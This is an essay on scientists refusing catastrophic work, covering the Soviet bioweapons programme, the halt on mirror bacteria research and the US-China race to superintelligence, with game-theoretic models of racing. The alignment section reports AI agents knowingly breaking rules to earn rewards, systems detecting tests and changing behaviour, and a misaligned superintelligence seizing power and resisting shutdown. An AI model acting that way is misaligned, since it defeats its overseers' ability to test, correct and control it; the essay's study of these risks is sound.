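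### Which conditions the programme met

The Soviet effort was a national programme, and its leaders defended it on the false premise that they were in a race. It partly met the condition that nobody knows a countermeasure. Its planners wanted agents that no vaccine or drug could stop, but Leitenberg says the stockpiles in 1990 still consisted of older, unmodified strains. Antibiotics worked against ordinary plague, for example, and a vaccine existed for smallpox. But countries stopped vaccinating after smallpox was eradicated in 1980, and Alibek said this made the virus one of the most important Soviet weapons.

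The programme endangered the builders' own country. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed between 65 and 100 people, by Alibek's estimate. Officials blamed tainted meat. Before the Second World War, a researcher who had unknowingly infected himself with plague travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and only quick action by the health authorities prevented an epidemic. Frontline asked Alibek whether the government would have vaccinated Russians in case a smallpox attack spread back to them. He replied that "nobody cared what would happen to the Russians", because the weapon was meant for total war.

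The programme did not meet the condition that catastrophe be the default outcome. If it had continued as planned, the weapons would have stayed in storage until the government decided to use them. Scientists who had left the programme thought one likely use was against the survivors of a nuclear war, in which case the weapons would have made an existing catastrophe worse. A contagious agent could also have escaped and caused a pandemic without anyone deciding to use it. This was a serious risk but not the expected result, whereas catastrophe might be the expected result of creating mirror bacteria, a proposed form of life that could be catastrophic if it escaped.

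The refusal rule therefore did not strictly require anyone to leave Biopreparat. The treaty was a simpler reason to refuse, since the Soviet government had promised not to do this work. That promise may or may not bind individual scientists as well as their government, but staff who knew about the treaty could have relied on it without estimating how many people the weapons might kill, and it applied however dangerous the agent was.

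### Why they went abroad

Soviet scientists could not safely refuse weapons work in public, as Bethe did when he explained on television why he would not work on the hydrogen bomb. In the 1930s Stalin's secret police arrested many microbiologists and put some of them to work in prison laboratories. The terror had ended long before Alibek resigned, but Kalinin still told him the director of an institute was not allowed to leave. Alibek left anyway and found a job with a Kazakh bank. His telephone began to click, policemen noted when he came and went, and a business associate warned him he was carrying secrets in his head. He told The Independent that the KGB wanted to talk to him and that someone was following him.

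Speaking publicly was more dangerous. In September 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a secret Moscow laboratory, co-wrote a newspaper article after realising that the military was developing a new chemical weapon in violation of Russia's commitments. The authorities persecuted and prosecuted him (Waller, 2016). This happened after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and they would presumably have punished open refusal more harshly ten years earlier. Scientists who left the country were safe from arrest and could say what they knew.

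People also stayed for reasons other than fear. Pasechnik described many of his colleagues as cynical. They had well-paid jobs and saw no reason to leave them.

Pasechnik and Alibek went beyond what the refusal rule permits by telling foreign governments about the programme, but they had a fairly good defence. Their government was secretly breaking a treaty and lying to the other signatories, and Pasechnik could not have relied on a complaint to Gorbachev, who was denying the programme himself. Speaking privately to governments that had given up biological weapons was also less likely to spread knowledge of how to make them than publishing would have been.

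Their disclosures probably achieved much more than the loss of their labour. Biopreparat gave Pasechnik's institute to another director, who denied when Urban visited in 1992 that it had ever been directly involved in making biological weapons. But the information Pasechnik took to Britain led to the Western protests and helped bring about the visit that changed Alibek's mind. Alibek then confirmed Pasechnik's account and gave the Americans a much fuller one. Rotblat and Harry Ellsberg, who were bound to secrecy, had no such influence when they left.

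The two defectors' role in ending the programme is harder to judge, because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the same time. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, banned offensive work in April 1992, before Alibek left. In September, after further defections, Britain and the United States got Russia to promise access to its military laboratories. American and European aid later helped to convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work, and foreigners could check them. But the talks about the military laboratories continued until 1996 and ended without an agreement. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

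## Mirror bacteria: scientists who stopped before a programme existed

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Some of them had spent years working towards that goal, but gave it up while it was still at least ten years away and explained their reasons publicly. Pasechnik and Alibek, by contrast, had to flee abroad before they could speak freely about the Soviet programme.

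The scientists were doing civilian research, some of it with public grants. They were not designing a weapon, no state had a programme to make one, and nobody defended the work by claiming to be in a race with a rival. The refusal rule therefore does not strictly apply. The case is useful because the scientists stopped for the reason at the centre of the rule. They thought success could lead to a global catastrophe, and they could not find a countermeasure.

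### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Its reversed parts would fit one another, so the cell should work as well as an ordinary one, but they would fit badly with the molecules of other living things.

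Evolution could not produce such an organism, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, and some drugs on the market contain mirror amino acids, which the body breaks down slowly. These molecules can't reproduce and, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), they are not a focus of concern.

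### Why existing defences might fail

Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that the immune system inspects, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. People, animals and plants could all be vulnerable in this way.

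Timothy Hand, an immunologist who signed the warning, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier stages of infection. The cells that detect and seize invaders also rely on chiral molecules, so the body might not recognise the infection.

Outside the body, viruses and other microbes limit the growth of ordinary bacteria. Natural viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to eat them. Fewer nutrients would be available to them, but the signatories think they could find enough non-chiral ones to live on. Mirror bacteria might then spread like an invasive species and keep infecting people, crops and wildlife.

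Most antibiotics would not work either, because they fit targets of only one handedness, and there would be no vaccine. WHO expects that companies could develop new drugs and vaccines but would struggle to make enough of them quickly and distribute them fairly, and the bacteria might become resistant. Protecting wild plants and animals would be even harder. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and specially made viruses, and concluded that nobody could deploy them widely enough. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute and another signatory, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of the authors had thought of a countermeasure good enough to "save the biosphere".

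The signatories doubted that mirror bacteria could be reliably contained. Designers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and other people could make a version without it. High-security laboratories also have accidents, such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

Still, the warning is more cautious than some of the headlines about it. The signatories "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they don't give a probability. They say nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerges that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is close to Jonas's ban, but halting work on mirror bacteria means giving up far less than halting work on the atomic bomb in wartime would have.

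### How the researchers changed their minds

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but for about thirty years nobody studied the danger thoroughly. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a meeting in February 2019 where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for ambitious projects that the US National Science Foundation could fund. Mirror bacteria became a favourite. Glass, who was there, recalled that everybody thought the idea was "cool" and that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were present.

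That year the foundation gave a group of researchers about $4 million to design and build mirror cells, according to the journalist Tom Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* says $3 million.) Public funders in China and Europe supported related work. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the chemist Jack Szostak says that one attraction was the challenge itself. Researchers had also hoped to make mirror molecules with mirror cells, but better chemical methods have made that unnecessary.

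Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began looking into the risk at about the same time, with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none could. Relman and Szostak brought together a larger group to try to show that mirror life would not wipe out humanity.

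Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the 2019 grant, joined this group and became convinced that the danger was real. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have been the first to raise it. Michael Kay, a biochemist who had also hoped to help create mirror life, changed his mind as well. Glass said he began "feeling ill" as he realised that his past twenty years of work on synthetic cells could contribute to a catastrophe.

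Like the physicists who checked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, several of the mirror-life researchers had a motive to find their work safe, but they concluded that it wasn't. They published a 299-page technical report so that outsiders could look for mistakes. The effort was not entirely independent, because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had paid for Esvelt's early research and helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the researchers co-founded to continue the work.

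### What they asked for and what followed

The signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. They asked authorities not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders to announce that they would not pay for it. They also wanted limits on making certain key components. Under their proposal, laboratories could continue to study mirror molecules and most kinds of synthetic cell, and could test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as long as they did not make the bacteria or their essential precursors.

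Other scientists soon supported the main request. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Two signatories of the original warning wrote in Think Global Health that year that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped. In June a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris also concluded that mirror organisms should not be created. Further meetings followed, including one in Manchester, and organisers planned another for Singapore in autumn 2026.

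Funders have probably made the most practical difference. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not support work towards mirror organisms. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before anyone could create a mirror organism. The Mirror Life Policy Working Group at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is drafting recommendations.

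Governments have mostly listened to advice. In January 2025 Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired a discussion in which participants wanted a clear distinction between mirror molecules and mirror organisms, but the Government Office for Science (2025) notes that their views were not government policy. Ireland found no sign of a moratorium in February 2026. In July people were still debating a moratorium, along with a possible ban under the Biological Weapons Convention.

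Mirror life was still hypothetical in November 2026, when Glickstein (2026) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. So the refusal seems to be holding, but it depends mainly on what scientists and funders have said they will do. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, but do not make clear whether any still have that goal.

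### Doubts about the danger

Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, 2026), biochemist David Perrin says the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak, because short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Other critics point out that certain sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms and immune systems recognise both. Perrin also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, and thinks chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He considers drug-resistant germs a greater threat.

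Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and survive poorly. According to slides from a US National Academies workshop, a mirror germ would also probably be bad at causing disease, because the molecules it used to attack its host would not fit the host either. But James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and signed the warning, told 80,000 Hours that a mirror bacterium would only need to grow to cause harm. An ordinary germ needs special tools partly because its host fights back, and a mirror germ might meet little resistance. Smith's argument fails if Perrin is right about the immune system.

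Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. Even if Perrin is right about antibiotics, hospitals could treat patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Ellington's argument is more damaging to the warning, because bacteria that died out in the wild would not need a countermeasure on that scale.

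Experiments could narrow the disagreement, and the centre is offering grants to study immune responses and antibiotics without using mirror bacteria. A few scientists have suggested creating the organisms to learn how to defend against them, but Relman objects that this would turn a hypothetical danger into a real one. The Institut Pasteur suggests studying natural bacteria in mirror-image surroundings, which should provide much of the same information without the risk.

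The critics have a stronger case when they defend research that stops short of organisms. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror life is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Much of this dispute concerns mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the structures that make a cell's proteins. Zhu thinks they could help produce medicines, but Adamala would draw the line there because they would bring mirror life too close. Sebastian Oehm, a signatory who co-founded a company working on mirror proteins, wants the line drawn well short of a living cell, because if it were drawn just before the disaster, even a small breach would put the world at risk.

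The line drawn in the original warning is close to the ICRC's test of significant contribution. That line will probably have to move as the science advances, because work that contributes little today could contribute a lot in ten years.

### Why refusing was easier

The researchers did not have to give up much, because nobody had built a factory or assembled a large staff, and most of them could continue with related work. Oehm thinks the choice is simpler than with many technologies because mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, and chemists can still make mirror molecules, which are useful and not very dangerous. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore agree to stop, since even a small chance is hard to justify for the sake of curiosity and products that can be made in other ways.

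Few people could have continued the work without these scientists. Smith cites estimates that creating mirror life would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so a scientist would need a rich backer as well as rare skills, and funders could stop the work by refusing to pay. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that further progress could make the work cheaper and bring it within reach of more people. For that reason, the signatories who wrote in Think Global Health want laws as well as self-restraint by scientists.

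Because no state had committed to creating mirror bacteria, the researchers also avoided the secrecy that kept Rotblat and Harry Ellsberg from influencing others. They briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Scientists working in China also signed the warning. An American who stopped was not disobeying the government and had no particular reason to think a Chinese rival would continue.

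Countries also had little reason to race to make mirror bacteria. The first to make them would gain no defence from them, and an escape would threaten its own people and crops. Only a group that wanted to do as much harm as possible would have a clear reason to build them. People who call for a ban on superintelligence cannot count on a similar lack of benefit from being first.

A government might still want mirror bacteria if it rejected the warning or thought it could control them as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues worry about both possibilities, and advise the United States to work openly with China and avoid statements that might start a competition. Suspicion can sustain a race after one side has stopped, as it did when the Soviet Union believed that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Kalra and colleagues also recommend that the United States commit itself not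 to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. A second programme would protect nobody, and containment might be impossible by the time the first experiment succeeded.

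## The national race to superintelligence

Superintelligence would be harder to give up than mirror bacteria, because many people expect that the first country to get it will dominate all the others. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, which could lead to superintelligence soon after.

### The case for racing

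Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published an influential argument for a national effort five months earlier. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he wrote that countries that have superintelligence would then have "complete dominance over those who don't". He and other analysts worry that even nuclear weapons might not protect the other countries, because superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a defence that stops every missile.

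The stakes would be especially high if a dictatorship won, because it could use superintelligence to watch and manipulate its own people and to defeat any country that opposed it. It might then never lose power. The loser of this race might never be able to catch up, as the loser of an ordinary arms race usually can.

Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make superintelligence safer. If two countries are level, either would risk falling behind by stopping to check its work. A country with a clear lead could use part of it to spend more time on safety and still finish first. The United States could then use its strong position to get other countries to accept international safety rules.

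Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they set out two further arguments for it. AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and make people much richer, so people lose out with each year of delay. Safety researchers may also need advanced AI systems to study and to help them with their work, so slowing AI development would slow safety research too.

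The argument about the lead is the best of these because it takes the danger seriously, but it works only if the leading country spends its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for safety. They also ask why China would wait while the United States finished building a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman add that winning the race could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, which would make a coup much easier.

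### What the two governments have done

The US government describes AI development as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative for the United States and its allies. Its actions have been less consistent. It has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful AI chip, under certain conditions. The Commerce Department then restricted remote access to some advanced chips on 16 November 2026, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

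Neither government is known to have started a programme like the one the commission wanted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that private corporations are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". The refusal rule therefore doesn't yet strictly apply to those projects' employees, though some have resigned over the danger.

It is also doubtful that China is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom both Rendall's group and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, found no support for that view in Chinese public statements or evidence about investment. He concluded that the story came almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that in a real race, countries would not let researchers move freely between rival laboratories or let companies publish their best models. The head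 of the Chinese technology company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment, but, like the American plans, it is a company's plan rather than a state's. Public evidence cannot rule out a secret state programme, however. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, though the chips and electricity needed for advanced AI would probably be harder to hide.

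In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. These are useful steps, but neither government has announced a limit on what it will build.

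Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead, and gave this as a reason not to share its work. Under Aschenbrenner's argument, such a lead would be a reason to slow down, because the country could use some of that time to work on safety. A lead that long would also weaken the race premise. But the lead may be smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

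### Whether anyone could control it

People who fear superintelligence mostly worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process, not from code that engineers write line by line. The process adjusts up to trillions of numbers inside the system until it performs well. Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that nobody can reliably explain why such a system made a particular choice, or adjust the numbers by hand to give it a particular goal.

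Training can also reward good behaviour that comes from the wrong motive. A system whose goal is to help its users may behave identically in training to one whose only goal is a high score, but very differently later. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to earn rewards, including the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. They also note that advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which makes good test results less reassuring.

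A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal might seize power to pursue it. Developers could not rely on learning from their mistakes, because they might have no chance to correct the first serious one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that if people start an unrestrained intelligence explosion with today's safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default".

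If they are right, a race to superintelligence meets the condition that catastrophe be the default outcome. Many other experts think catastrophe is possible but don't expect it. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at between 10% and 25%. On Amodei's estimate, catastrophe is less likely than not, so the strict version of the refusal rule would not apply. But even 10% is more than 30,000 times the limit attributed to Compton, and Scher's group argues that no government should accept it.

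Some people think developers will probably be able to control superintelligence because AI itself will help. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher to help align more powerful systems, and Google DeepMind also expects AI to improve human oversight. This might work, but developers would have to trust the first automated researcher before they had solved alignment. The plan also needs time, and a race would leave less of it.

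Others doubt that superintelligence will be so powerful. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. He also questions whether people can usefully analyse a threat they can't yet conceive of. Rendall's group replies that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. Factories and armies also take time to adopt even a brilliant invention.

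If these doubts are justified, a rival with somewhat better AI would be dangerous but could not impose permanent rule on a nuclear power, which weakens the case for racing as well as the case for fear. As Katzke and Futerman argue, the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for would also make losing control of it disastrous. The race therefore makes the most sense to people who think superintelligence would be extremely powerful and their own country could probably control it. They may be right, but nobody has demonstrated a reliable method of control.

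### A two-country example

A simple calculation shows when racing would be in a country's interest. Suppose a country values a global catastrophe at −100, losing the race without a catastrophe at −20, winning without one at +20, and nobody racing at 0. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins, while two countries that race each have an equal chance of winning.

Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 50% if one country races alone and 60% if both do. If the rival races, the country's two choices are equally bad:

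Abstaining: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−20) = −60

Racing: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × (−20) = −60

If the rival abstains, abstaining too is worth 0 and racing is worth −40, because a 50% chance of catastrophe far outweighs a 50% chance of winning.

| | Rival abstains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country abstains** | 0 | −60 |
| **Country races** | −40 | −60 |

The tie depends on how dangerous the rival would be by itself, and therefore on how much risk the country adds by entering the race. If both race, the risk is 60% and racing is worth −60. If the rival racing alone brought a 40% risk, abstaining would be worth −52, which is better than racing. If the rival alone brought a 55% risk, abstaining would be worth −64, and racing would be slightly better.

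With equal chances of winning, racing against a determined rival is better only if

added risk < (chance that the rival's race ends safely) × (harm of losing ÷ harm of catastrophe)

If the rival alone brings a 50% risk of catastrophe, the limit is 0.5 × 20/100, or 10 percentage points. If the rival alone brings a 90% risk, the limit falls to 2 points, because the country has little left to lose by abstaining. The limit also falls if catastrophe is worse. Someone who values it at −1,000, with the other values unchanged, should accept only 1 extra point when the rival brings a 50% risk.

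A high risk of catastrophe is therefore not enough to show that racing is against the national interest. In the 55% case, catastrophe is more likely than not whatever the country does, but the country still fares slightly better by racing. The refusal rule would nevertheless forbid people to help. Here the rule really does conflict with the national interest, so it needs some other justification.

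The example also shows why it matters so much whether the rival is committed to racing. Both countries would much prefer that neither raced. But if racing alone carried a risk below about 17%, each country would rather race alone and probably win than join its rival in abstaining, so each would be tempted to break an agreement. These numbers describe the choices of whole countries, and one worker's refusal would usually change the risks far less.

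### How much risk a competitor adds

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by the economist Polborn (2025), presents a model that helps to explain why a second competitor could be so dangerous. Each player, which could be a country or a company, decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology more powerful but also more dangerous. Nobody knows exactly how loose the restrictions can be before they cause a catastrophe, and if any player passes that point, everyone suffers. If nobody does, the players compete for a prize, and a player with looser restrictions is more likely to win.

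The overall danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any player adopts. A more cautious player who keeps tighter ones is less likely to win and makes nobody safer, so it loosens them to match. A player has reason to hold back only if loosening its own restrictions further would increase the danger. The player who values victory most will loosen them furthest, and in equilibrium, where no player would gain by changing course alone, all the others choose the same restrictions.

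Polborn then works out an example in which the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. In the safest equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

N is the number of players. π is how much the most eager player values victory compared with how much it fears catastrophe. α measures how decisive looser restrictions are. In a two-player race, a player whose restrictions are 10% looser than its rival's wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30.

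The table shows the risk when π is 0.1, which means every player fears catastrophe at least ten times as much as it values victory.

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6% | 39% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

Two careful rivals can therefore accept a 42% risk of a disaster they both dread, because a small advantage would probably decide who wins. If α is high enough, they abandon all restraint. Polborn also finds that two is the most dangerous number of players, as long as no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe. With more players, relaxing restraint slightly is less likely to change who wins, so each player is less tempted to do it. A single developer would have no rival to beat and so no reason to take the extra risk.

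This supports the view that a country adds a lot of danger by becoming the second competitor. But the players in the model can't drop out, negotiate or attack each other, and they all agree on how the danger depends on the restrictions. In reality, a lone developer that wrongly believed its system was safe might still cause a catastrophe. The finding about two players also depends on how the model works. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, expect additional countries to make restraint harder, drawing on an earlier model in which only the winner's precautions matter.

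A new competitor could also increase the danger by causing a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished. A limited attack might seem less dangerous than permanent defeat. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

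### When restraint serves a country's interest

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race. Promises are not enough when survival is at stake, but reliable inspections could remove the reason to race.

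They reach this conclusion by accepting the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and want above all to survive. But they admit that such a government might still build it. Suppose the United States expects a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction, building is the lesser risk.

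That last assumption makes a big difference. If China would also lose control 10% of the time, and Chinese domination would be only a fifth as bad as extinction, the expected loss from holding back would equal a 5.6% risk of extinction. That is better than the 10% risk from building, provided that the United States cares only about avoiding disaster and not about winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept that AGI could be built soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who wins, and that a rival is racing or likely to. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might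 not gain a decisive advantage. Gaining one may require a large lead, and rivals could steal the winner's models or interfere with its work. With these changes, a country whose rival doesn't race gets 3 whether or not it races itself.

The numbers are only a ranking of the outcomes, and a country whose rival races still does better by racing too, scoring 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that by starting to race, a country makes its rival more likely to race. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it doesn't resolve the hardest case for the refusal rule, in which the rival is already racing and will not stop.

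Roussel and colleagues come closer to that case. In their model, two countries choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing country wins, and pausing to make development as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. The best choice depends on how bad each country thinks losing control would be compared with the value of winning. For evenly matched countries, their formulas give these thresholds:

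| Conditions | Both race if catastrophe is less than | Both pause if it is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

Between the two thresholds, each country pauses only if it expects the other to. Above the higher one, each pauses even if the other races. A government that considered human extinction ten times as bad as victory was good would therefore pause out of self-interest, even if its rival kept racing. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence helps because neither side can be confident that cutting corners will bring victory. If one country is ahead, the outcome can be worse, because the leader may pause while the other takes risks to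 overtake it.

A country that pauses in this model gives up less than one that refuses to build the weapon at all, because it still wins about 18% of the time against an equal rival that races, in the first case in the table. The model ends when one country succeeds, although in reality the loser might build its own system and create a second danger. Roussel and colleagues think that governments now have only limited room for a mutual pause, but that growing concern about losing control could expand it.

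Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States should avoid provoking a race, which could lead to an American defeat, a war or a loss of control. Their argument does not use a formal model or assume that superintelligence would certainly bring dominance. They also recommend safety research that a country can do alone and then share, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

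Dung co-wrote three of the four papers, so their conclusions are more alike than those of four independent studies would be. Two of Roussel's co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These connections don't make the papers' calculations wrong. The main disagreement with advocates of racing is about the inputs to such calculations, especially how bad defeat would be and how likely the rival is to hold back.

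### Ways to avoid the race

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

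The call states a goal but not how to enforce it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want many of the capabilities that make AI dangerous, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. This objection is strong against promises but weaker against an agreement with inspections.

Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI systems.

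Inspectors could check compliance because advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments would find the existing chips and track new ones, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence with fewer chips. This restriction is probably its weakest part, since governments can track chips much more easily than research. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available computers, so an agreement might only delay it.

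Inspections can also fail if they show too little for the two sides to trust each other, or so much that they reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI and could be kept apart from military computers. The draft agreement would put inspectors in every large computing centre, which suggests that the problem may be harder than they think. The draft acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

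Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence between states instead. Each government would threaten to disable a rival's project if it seemed likely to produce a superintelligence that could dominate or destroy other countries. If every government believed these threats, none would try to build one. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the major powers are already close to this position, and that a national project like the one the commission recommended would invite attempts to disable it.

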